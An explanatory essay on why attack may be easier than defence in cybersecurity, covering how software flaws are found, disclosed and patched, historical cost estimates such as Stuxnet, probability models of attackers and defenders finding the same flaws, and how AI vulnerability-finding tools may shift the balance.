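# Why attack is often easier than defence in cybersecurity, and who gets powerful vulnerability tools first

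## How software flaws are found, used and fixed

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping people from reading, changing or disabling computers and data without the owner's permission. An intruder may steal a password, trick an employee into giving one away, or use a mistake in the software. The computer's owner did not make the mistake, usually cannot see it, and has to wait for somebody else to correct it.

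A mistake in software or hardware is a vulnerability, or flaw, when it lets someone make the system do what its owner did not allow. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls. Many programming mistakes make a program slow or wrong without letting an outsider control it. Even people who hunt for flaws confuse these ordinary bugs with vulnerabilities. Most of the bugs that reach the security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, are ordinary ones, according to the project's reporting rules, *Security bugs*.

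An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Building one takes more work after someone finds the flaw, and some flaws never lead to one.

### One flaw from beginning to end

Suppose a volunteer writes a free library (a reusable piece of code) that opens scanned documents. Each scan states how much data it contains, and the volunteer forgets to check that figure against the amount that actually arrives. Ordinary scans open normally, but one with a false figure makes the program overwrite memory it shouldn't, and someone who prepares such a scan carefully enough can take control of the program. A company builds the library into a patient-records system that it sells to 200 hospitals.

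All 200 hospitals are exposed from the day they install the software, even though nobody knows about the flaw yet. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, measures exposure from the release of the flawed code until the user installs the correction, whether or not anyone has noticed the mistake. How easily an outsider could reach the flaw depends on the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider can try to get into a system. NIST's definition also includes the points where an attacker can take data out. A hospital that accepts scans by email and through a patient website gives outsiders two ways to reach the flaw, while one that only scans its own paper gives them almost none.

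A flaw in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) typically went undetected for 218 weeks, a little over four years, according to *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from the code-hosting company GitHub. This is probably an overestimate, because the report counts every version that might contain the flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, looked at severe flaws that had been in code for ten years or more. Among records where the age of the code is known, monthly reports of these old flaws between July and October 2026 ran at 6 to 11 times the previous year's rate. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2 to 3 percent of records, so nobody can say how many more such flaws remain.

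Then somebody finds the flaw. It is called a zero-day as long as the volunteer does not know about it or has had no time to fix it, because the volunteer has had zero days to respond. What happens next depends almost entirely on who found it.

A criminal might write an exploit and use it to steal patient records or lock them for ransom. Another finder might sell to an exploit broker, who buys exploits and resells them, often to governments. An intelligence agency might also find the flaw itself. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, spies on foreign systems and helps defend American ones, so it could use the flaw but also has a reason to want it fixed. US officials settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In each case, few people know of the flaw, and all 200 hospitals remain exposed, with no fix to install.

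Attackers can exploit a flaw for months before anyone discloses it. In a 2012 study described in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that had been used this way. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. After the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as a factor of 100,000. The sample is small and old, and it can include only attacks that eventually came to light. But the size of the increase suggests that attackers tend to use a secret flaw against a few chosen victims, and that disclosure puts everyone who has not yet fixed it at risk.

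### Reporting, patching and publishing

An independent researcher who finds the flaw and wants it fixed can write to the volunteer directly or go through a bug bounty, which is a standing offer of money for reported flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes a third option, a coordinator, which is a go-between such as the Zero Day Initiative or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* uses the word "vendor" for whoever created or maintains the product, so even an unpaid volunteer is a vendor, responsible for checking that the report is true, deciding how urgent it is and preparing a fix. The hospital is a "deployer", whose tasks in the guide's table come mainly at the end, when it receives the warning and installs the fix.

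Most researchers who report flaws follow some form of coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish after a fix or a deadline, usually 90 days. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has a *90+30 policy*. If the maker releases a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. If there is no fix after 90 days, the team normally publishes anyway. The 90-day deadline drops to 7 days when attackers are already using the flaw. The Linux kernel's developers instead count from when they have a good fix, which they hold back for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

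During this period, the researcher and the volunteer know about the flaw, and perhaps the records company and a coordinator do too. More people may learn of it than the researcher intends. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, so a government may learn of a flaw long before the product's users do. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and as the secrecy lasts longer. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). All 200 hospitals remain exposed throughout this period, and for most of it they don't know about the flaw.

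The volunteer adds the missing check and releases a new version of the library. This change, called a patch, removes the vulnerability, but it protects only users who have installed it. The company has to put the new library into its records system, test the result and ship it, and then each hospital has to install the update. Meanwhile, anyone can read the volunteer's code, and an attacker who compares the old and new versions can see which check was missing.

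Next the flaw receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. MITRE, a non-profit company, maintains the catalogue, which dates from 1999. The US government pays for it through the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps to defend government networks and critical infrastructure. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that MITRE also authorises software makers and research groups around the world to assign numbers, which they can reserve before they publish any details. The number only identifies the flaw, so that the volunteer, the company and the hospital's technicians all know they mean the same one.

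The catalogue has grown very fast. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news report, while another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use only about 1.4 percent of the listed flaws. A hospital's technicians therefore need to know which few entries are urgent. To help with this, CISA publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used.

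Software makers sometimes release a patch only after the flaw has become public. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced flaws in Java libraries and the projects that depend on them. In 106 cases, a little under a fifth of the total, the fixed version came out after the flaw had appeared in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Projects that used those libraries had no fix to install for weeks to months after the flaw became public.

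Once the patch is out and the CVE entry is public, anyone can learn about the flaw. Each hospital is safe from this flaw once it installs the update, but one that waits until spring is in more danger than before, because the flaw in its system is now public. The flaw remains a danger until the last of the 200 hospitals has installed the patch or switched off the old system, which for some systems never happens.

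Outsiders can seldom reconstruct this sequence for a real flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected public evidence on 3,758 flaws that attackers had used. They could date the disclosure for 98 percent of them but a patch for only 15.7 percent, and they found no date for when the maker was told about any of them. Many of the attack dates were only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years late. The records are therefore worst for the period before a flaw becomes public, when it matters most who knows about it. Any argument about who usually learns of flaws first has to do without good records of that period.

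### Three ways of finding flaws

The oldest way to find a flaw is to read the code. A skilled reader follows what a program does with data from outside and asks what would happen if that data were not what the programmer expected. Reading can catch subtle logic errors that don't cause crashes, but it is slow, and good readers are scarce. When the maker keeps the source code private, outsiders have to work from the finished program, which is slower still.

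Fuzzing automates the search for flaws. A fuzzer feeds software enormous numbers of damaged or random inputs and records which of them make it crash. It might well find the false length in the volunteer's scan format, because it routinely tries wrong numbers in files. It is less useful for finding a mistake that causes no crash, such as a page that shows one patient's file to another. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2021 count of 23,907 reports from OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects. Fuzzers and other automatic scanners also raise false alarms, and for years human experts had to sort the real flaws from the rest, prove them and write the repairs.

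AI models have begun to take over that work as well. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read code much as a person does and guess where a check may be missing. If it is set up as an agent, which can run programs and act on the results, it can then write a test and use the result to revise its guess. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2024 models mostly carried out single steps inside a process that people had designed. By October 2025, agents could find, prove and patch flaws in real software without human help, some months before Anthropic gave selected partners its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview.

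The quality of the results has varied widely. When the AI agent XBOW submitted its findings to bug bounties in 2025, the companies running them judged 72 percent of its 886 closed reports genuine. In the same year, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, could confirm only about 5 percent of all the reports they received, including many invalid ones written with AI.

AI's share of the growth in CVE entries is uncertain. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. Lbath and colleagues found that under 3 percent of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most records list no tool at all, so the true share could be far higher.

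Reading code, fuzzing and AI models work equally well for defenders and attackers. Lbath and colleagues single out patching as the one task they assessed that mainly helps defenders.

### Cost, timing and sharing

Arguments about AI and cybersecurity often run together a claim about cost, a claim about timing and a claim about sharing.

One claim is that attack is easier than defence. For example, a criminal needs only one way into a hospital's systems, but the hospital has to close every way in, including those through code its staff have never heard of. Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop them.

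The claim about timing is that new ways of finding flaws reach criminals and intelligence agencies before they reach civilian defenders. Civilian defenders are the software makers, open-source maintainers, companies, hospitals, utilities and civilian agencies such as CISA that protect systems and run no attacks of their own. Checking this historical claim means finding out who had which tool in which year.

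Whether attack is easier than defence is a separate question from who gets new tools first. Even if software makers got every new tool a full year before anyone else, attack might still be far easier, because the makers would have to find all of their mistakes and get a patch onto every machine, while an attacker would need only one mistake they had missed. Spy agencies might still get every new tool first if defence were easy, because they have large budgets and keep their methods secret.

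Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records issued by makers for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, against 1.6 times for records from third parties such as outside researchers. They take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI searching so far. This is some evidence against the idea that defenders always come last, but it doesn't show what defence costs. The evidence is also one-sided, because criminals and spy agencies don't file records of flaws they find and keep to themselves.

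The claim about sharing is a recommendation about how developers should give civilian defenders AI tools that find flaws. A developer could give defenders a model some months early, restrict the model or a version with fewer refusals to vetted users, or publish it for everyone. Recommending any of these requires reasons beyond the facts about cost and timing. A person could accept that attack is cheap and that spies usually come first, and still oppose wide sharing because volunteers like the one in the example cannot repair flaws as fast as a model would find them. Another person could reject both of those claims and still support early access, because a software maker can correct a mistake more easily before 200 hospitals are running the software.

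## What it means for attack to be easier than defence

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of breaking into a system with the cost of preventing the break-in. If a criminal can break into a hospital for $10,000, and the hospital would have to spend $1 million to keep that criminal out, attack has the advantage by a hundred to one. If breaking in cost $1 million and keeping the criminal out cost $10,000, defence would have the advantage, even if the criminal could afford to break in anyway.

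The idea comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a state has to spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack it. States can make themselves safe without threatening their neighbours if defence is cheaper, but each has a reason to strike first if attack is cheaper. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann expressed this comparison as a ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's forces. People can misjudge this ratio. Most European leaders in 1914 expected attack to bring a quick victory, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

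Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites a military rule of thumb that an invading army needs to be three times the size of the army it faces. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity, though Lohn found no consensus among scholars. Software has no territory to take, so researchers have also stretched the term "offence-defence balance" to cover the damage attacks do, the political influence they bring, and even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that one definition could cover all of this. Comparing the costs of attack and defence comes closest to what people usually mean when they call attack easier.

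### Claims that sound the same

Attackers have more options than defenders, but they don't necessarily spend less. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, including that they can choose the victim, the time and the goal. But they still have to break into whichever victim they choose. Lohn also collected nine arguments for the defender, including that defenders decide how to build the network.

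Frequent attacks are also weak evidence that attack is easier than defence. Rebecca Slayton (2017) writes in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that this belief is understandable because news of break-ins is so common. But attacks may be frequent because there are many criminals, because victims pay well, or because attackers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. The number of recorded attacks also depends on how hard people look for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by experts from many countries, gives two possible reasons for the recent rise in attacks: AI may be helping attackers, or defenders may be detecting more of what was already going on.

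Nobody has the figures to show whether attackers usually win. As Slayton notes in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), companies and governments conceal many break-ins, and successful intruders rarely reveal their earlier failed attempts, which are part of the cost. In 2015 she asked an organiser of the NSA's Cyber Defense Exercise, a training contest, how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organisers had never collected the number, because recording attempts would have distracted the people making them. Even a reliable success rate would not show whether attack is easier than defence, because it leaves out what each side spent. An agency might succeed, for example, only by spending $100 million to get past a $1 million defence.

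### Skill, organisation and goals

Slayton, who teaches at Cornell University, argues that the balance depends on the people and organisations that run the software, not on the technology alone. She accepts that complicated software somewhat favours the attacker, because it contains so many flaws that defenders are unlikely to find them all first. But a well-run organisation can offset much of this advantage. A company can check its programs for common errors before selling them, and its staff can inspect the whole system, while an outsider sees only the parts that face outward. Slayton attributes most failures of defence up to 2017 to poor management.

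The attacker's goal matters just as much. Stealing any patient's records is simpler than changing one patient's drug dose without any nurse noticing, which requires learning how that ward works. Slayton therefore thinks it makes sense to speak of a balance between attack and defence only for a specific operation between two specific adversaries.

Slayton departs from Glaser and Kaufmann here. They assumed that both sides would use their forces as well as possible, which keeps differences in skill out of the ratio, whereas she puts those differences at the centre. Her view makes generalising harder but still possible. She grants that defence is usually the more complex task, so a typical criminal may well have the advantage over a typical hospital.

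Her definition also includes benefits. It compares the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's benefit minus cost, so an expensive attack can still be worth making.

### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* tests the argument on Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It spread through flaws in Microsoft Windows, several of them zero-days, but did damage only where it found the Siemens equipment that controlled the plant's centrifuges. Natanz was not connected to the internet, so the program had to get in on removable media such as memory sticks.

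Slayton estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran spent only tens of millions on defence. The attack set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months. Most of the money went on intelligence, because the attackers needed to know the methods and settings that Iranian engineers used to control pressure in the centrifuges, and engineers tend to pass on such details by word of mouth. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analyst who estimated that hiding the attack took well over half of the development cost, because the damage had to look like the result of unreliable machinery.

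An earlier estimate reached the opposite conclusion. *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (Malone, 2012), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimated that the attack cost $4.7 million and the defence $34.3 million, or about $7 of defence for every dollar of attack. For the attack, Malone added up four years' pay for ten programmers, their computing costs and one centrifuge to practise on, plus 25 percent for secrecy, but included nothing for spies. For the defence, Malone averaged three rough guesses at Iran's nuclear budget and counted the whole share that might go on security, including guards and fences.

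Both estimates put the cost of the defence in the tens of millions. They differ more than twentyfold on the cost of the attack, mostly because Slayton counts the intelligence work and Malone leaves it out. Slayton's accounting is better here, since the program would have been useless without that intelligence. But her figures are accurate only to the nearest factor of ten, as she says. Such costs are very hard to estimate. For the 2007 attacks that flooded Estonian websites with traffic, Malone calculated an attack-to-defence cost ratio of 1 to 424 by comparing a month's rent of hijacked computers with the security budgets of the Estonian government and several companies. Lohn and other researchers have found cost estimates for attack operations that differ by a factor of a million.

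Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, an enormous operation against an isolated target with rather cheap security. Slayton replies that scholars study the Cuban missile crisis because it mattered, not because it was typical, and that Russian hackers have since caused blackouts in Ukraine. Both agree that serious attacks are difficult and expensive. Stuxnet is enough to refute the claim that attack is always cheaper, but a hospital can learn very little from it about criminals who want a ransom. Slayton also says that simply breaking into information systems is easy and fairly cheap.

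Stuxnet was still worth its high cost to the attackers. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's programme at around $10 billion a year. If that is right, a delay of almost three months was worth more than $2 billion to the attackers, several times what they probably spent.

### A break-in takes more than one step

People often say that the attacker needs only one flaw. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) presents this claim alongside the objection that an attack commonly takes several actions, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice.

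Take the hospital with the flawed scanning library. A criminal who uses the flaw to get in still has to gain wider permissions, reach the server that holds the records, find the backups, and lock everything before anyone intervenes. That makes five steps. If each works 80 percent of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

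The criminal fails two times out of three, even though each step will probably work. If the hospital cuts the chance that one step works to 40 percent, the criminal's overall chance of success falls to 16 percent. The hospital can do this without fixing every flaw, for example by keeping backups offline or paying someone to watch for odd logins at night.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, which they often aren't. One stolen administrator's password may get the criminal through three steps at once. An alarm at the second step can alert staff to watch for the rest, but only if someone reads it.

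It also covers only one attempt. A criminal who fails at one hospital can try the next, and ten independent attempts at 33 percent each give a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Someone who tries all 200 hospitals can expect to succeed at about 65. The slogan therefore fits a criminal who will take anybody's money much better than a spy who wants one particular file and may get no second chance after an alarm. One of Lohn's two lists includes the point that attackers need only one success, and the other includes the point that they must penetrate all defences. Both can hold, because an attacker can choose among many routes but has to get past every obstacle on the chosen route.

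### A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders

A controlled test can at least give both sides the same conditions. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking legally. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to break into the opponent's. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The 23 matches gave 46 machines, each with one attacker and one defender.

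| What counts as success | Machines, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets in | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patches a flaw and all services stay available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender does both and nobody breaks in | 7 | 15.2% |

On the simplest comparison, defenders succeeded 54.3 percent of the time and attackers 28.3 percent. If the two rates were equal, a gap that large would turn up only about 2 times in 100. But a defender succeeded on this measure by patching a single flaw, even if others remained or something else broke. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and knocked services offline. The defenders' lead disappeared once they had to keep the services running, and neither of the stricter defence rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3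 percent.

A sample of 46 machines is too small to support Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that attack and defence are nearly equal. On the strictest measure, their margin of error runs from a defence lead of about 4 percentage points to an attack lead of about 30.

The strictest measure is also hard for defenders to meet. Attackers got into 13 machines and defenders met every condition on 7. On the other 26, nobody broke in, but the defender had either patched nothing or disrupted a service. Attackers therefore failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, or 72 percent, in some cases because the attacking agent was clumsy.

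So the same matches can show defence far ahead, roughly level or possibly behind, depending on the measure. The right measure depends on what the defender needs. A software maker that tests patches before release can reasonably count patches. A hospital needs a working records system, so a repair that takes the system down is a failure, perhaps as harmful as the attack. Attackers also do worse when the goal is harder. Of the 13 agents that got in, 6 captured the first of two hidden files that served as prizes, and 1 took full control of the machine. The 15-minute limit probably explains part of that decline.

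Both sides had the same model and the same time, so the contest does not measure the balance as a ratio of costs. But defenders started with full control of their machines and attackers with only an address, much as in real life. People sometimes had to step in and redirect the agents. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches both have ties to Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

### Which side AI might help

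Four general assessments from April 2025 to February 2026 differ on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, though a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AI has on balance helped defenders so far but may stop doing so. Lohn and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* take no position on which side AI favours.

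The sources agree most on reliability. An attacker can rerun an AI tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital can't accept a tool that breaks the records system one time in ten, as the defending agents in the contest might well have done. Withers and Lohn both list this as an advantage for attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which makes the tools hard to adopt.

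Withers also argues that the cost of searching favours attackers. Older automatic tools cost little to run, so a defender could use them everywhere, but the most capable AI models need far more computing power. Suppose a thorough search costs $1,000 per component and a hospital's systems contain 5,000 components. The hospital would have to pay $5 million to search everything, while an attacker could search the 20 most promising components for $20,000. The argument is weaker than it looks because the attacker may find nothing in those 20, and because hospitals with the same software can share the results of one search. If the software's makers search each component once on behalf of 200 hospitals, the cost comes to $25,000 per hospital. The attacker's cost advantage therefore depends largely on whether defenders pool their work.

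AI could also weaken the multi-step objection. Withers notes that sophisticated attacks have needed months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which helps to explain why they played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI system that carried out a whole attack without people would remove most of that labour. If it also raised the odds of each of the five steps in the hospital example from 80 to 95 percent, the chance of completing all five would rise from 33 to 77 percent, and further attempts would cost very little. Defenders can also use AI's speed to watch their networks and respond to intruders, which is largely how AI has helped them so far.

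Guo and colleagues base their forecast partly on how AI was already being used. Defenders had begun to use it to detect threats, but not widely to sort or repair reported flaws, and repair is slow in any case. But they also found that most AI attacks on software had happened only in research, while AI-assisted fraud and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) were already widespread. So in 2025, the clearest evidence that AI helped attackers came from attacks that deceive people, which don't require a software flaw.

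All four assessments predate the steep rise in reports of old flaws that Lbath and colleagues found in the second half of 2026. AI's effect also varies from task to task, much as Slayton's argument would suggest. In one kind of attack, someone offers a volunteer maintainer a helpful-looking patch that hides a new flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research that puts the cost of this attack at about a thousandth of the cost of defending against it, with automatic checks catching only around 62 percent of the bad patches. Finding and fixing flaws in one's own code looks better for defenders. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the finalists' AI systems together found 77 percent and patched 61 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code.

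## The race to find the same flaw

The claim that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must find them all assumes that both sides are racing to find mistakes in the same software. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) restates the claim for the age of AI, but the best-known version with numbers is in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001).

### Paddy and Brian

Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, imagines that Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian works for the army and has to stop him. Both test a large product such as Windows 2000, which Anderson supposes has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours, on average, to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments,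 which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

If there are a million bugs and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average, a tester finds some bug about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one a year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also 1 percent.

Anderson's text says Brian finds 100,000 bugs a year, or 10 percent of the total, but he would need 100 million hours a year to do that. Anderson expected Brian to find Paddy's bug within ten years. The corrected rate makes the defender's position worse. After ten years, Brian will have found slightly under 10 percent of the bugs, while Paddy will have found ten bugs. Brian would need about 69 years for an even chance of finding any particular bug. Anderson adds that Microsoft would have started ignoring Brian's emails long before the ten years were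 up.

Anderson considered three things that might help the defender. If only 1 percent of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 helpers to find one a year, but that is still a hundredth of Brian's effort, and Brian still finds only 1 percent of the bugs that matter. If half of the serious bugs are of the same type, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might eliminate them all without anyone having to find them. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make work harder for developers who write applications for their systems.

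### The chance that one flaw gets through

The same reasoning works for any two searchers. Suppose the defender has found and fixed a fraction p of the flaws, and the attacker, searching separately, finds k of them. If all flaws are equally easy to find, the defender has already fixed any given one of the attacker's finds with probability p, and has fixed all k with probability p multiplied by itself k times. So the attacker holds at least one usable flaw with probability

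1 − p^k

If Paddy, the attacker, has found one bug and Brian, the defender, has fixed 1 percent of all the bugs, there is a 99 percent chance that Paddy's bug still works. If Brian had fixed 99 percent, the chance would be only 1 percent. But if Paddy had found 100 bugs, the chance that at least one still worked would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, even after Brian had fixed 99 percent.

| Share of flaws the defender has fixed | Attacker finds 1 | Attacker finds 10 | Attacker finds 100 |
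|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

This is the strongest form of the claim. Even if a defender fixes 90 percent of all flaws, an attacker who has found 100 will almost certainly still have one that works. But the table is only arithmetic, and nobody has measured p for a large program, because that would require knowing how many flaws it contains. The result also assumes that there are many flaws, that all are equally hard to find, that the two sides find them independently, and that new flaws don't replace the old ones. And a usable flaw gets the attacker through only one step of a break-in.

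The premise that all flaws are equally hard to find is the easiest to reject. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap AI models could find 95 published flaws again. The AI system of the researchers' employer, the security company AISLE, had discovered these flaws. The researchers told each model which files to examine and let it try four times. When the models also had a short briefing on the software, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Most of the 21 were in web languages, while nine of the 11 were in C, the language of much operating-system and encryption software.

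Unequal difficulty helps the defender, because both sides tend to find the easy flaws. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and the defender has fixed 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones, half of the total. If nine in ten of the attacker's finds are easy ones, the chance that the defender has already fixed a given find is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

rather than 0.5. The hard flaws remain, however, for anyone with the skill or money to find them.

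### Do flaws run out?

Fixing one flaw in a program that has a million hardly changes what an attacker will find next year, but if the program has only a hundred, each fix leaves noticeably fewer to find, and people should find fewer flaws as the program ages.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), looked for such a decline in a US government database and mostly failed to find one. Reports of flaws in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no clear downward trend as the systems got older. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear fall. Under the estimate most favourable to bug hunting, half of the flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but Rescorla concluded that the supply might not be shrinking at all.

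Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion from this. Publishing a flaw along with its fix exposes everyone who is slow to install the fix. Keeping quiet does harm only if a criminal finds the same flaw. If r is the chance of that, publishing reduces the expected harm only when

r × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks

If r were 10 percent, secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much harm as public ones for publishing to be worthwhile. If the supply of flaws were almost endless, r would be close to zero and publishing would nearly always do harm. Rescorla acknowledged that people sometimes rediscover flaws and that the data was "in quite bad shape".

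Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), repeated the test with better data on one system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They traced 140 flaws through its version history to find out when each had entered the code, and found that 87 were already in the first version they studied, released in May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that people had found 67.6 percent of the old flaws by the end of the study, which would leave about 40.

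So OpenBSD's supply of old flaws was shrinking slowly. Half of those that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find. If the defenders had fixed 67.6 percent of the old flaws, the formula gives an attacker who had found two a 54 percent chance that at least one still worked.

Reports can also fall because fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they had no record of how many hours people spent searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, as one would expect if the number of fixes partly reflects effort. Still, the OpenBSD trend continued over a longer period. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed the system for 22 years, to 2020, and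 found that known flaws per line of code fell in almost every release. Firefox showed a similar decline over nine years, though it had roughly ten times as many flaws per line. Recent releases may look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

AI searches have since found many flaws that older methods missed. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) described a 23-year-old flaw that the company's models had found in OpenBSD's kernel, which could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. For several years, each release of the Linux kernel fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers, but TechSpot (2026) reported in September that AI searches were pushing the figure to nearly 2,000. A falling rate of reports therefore means, at most, that people are running out of flaws their current methods can find. Ozment and Schechter were right that flaws can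 run out, but their estimate that 40 were left covered only those that the tools of 2005 could find.

### Why more searching can help attackers first and defenders later

If both sides get better at finding flaws, it isn't obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, answered the question with a simple model. A program has N flaws, and no new ones appear. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other, and the number each finds grows in step with effort until none are left. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. While neither side has found everything, the attacker can therefore expect to hold

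A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. The table shows what happens in a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance the defender missed a given find | Zero-days the attacker holds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, and extra searching gives the attacker more zero-days, or flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Once the defender has found more than half of all the flaws, it finds the attacker's zero-days faster than the attacker can find new ones. If the defender works three times as hard as the attacker, the number of zero-days peaks at about 8 rather than 25, but the peak still comes when the defender has found half of the flaws.

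The trend turns in the defender's favour long before the defender is safe, however. When each side has found 90 flaws, well after that turning point, the attacker still holds nine zero-days on average, as many as when each side had found ten. The average doesn't fall to one until the defender has found 99. Attackers could therefore keep getting in for years even if defence wins in the long run.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this rise and fall:

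- A flaw that both sides have found is useless to the attacker.
- With enough effort, the defender can find every flaw.
- With less effort, the attacker is likely to find some flaw the defender has missed.
- The attacker gains something from even one such flaw, and nothing if there are none.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors get in each other's way when a ship launches too many. If so, more missiles on both sides would favour the attacker. The first condition is the weak point for software, because a flaw that both sides have found stays useful to the attacker until users install the patch.

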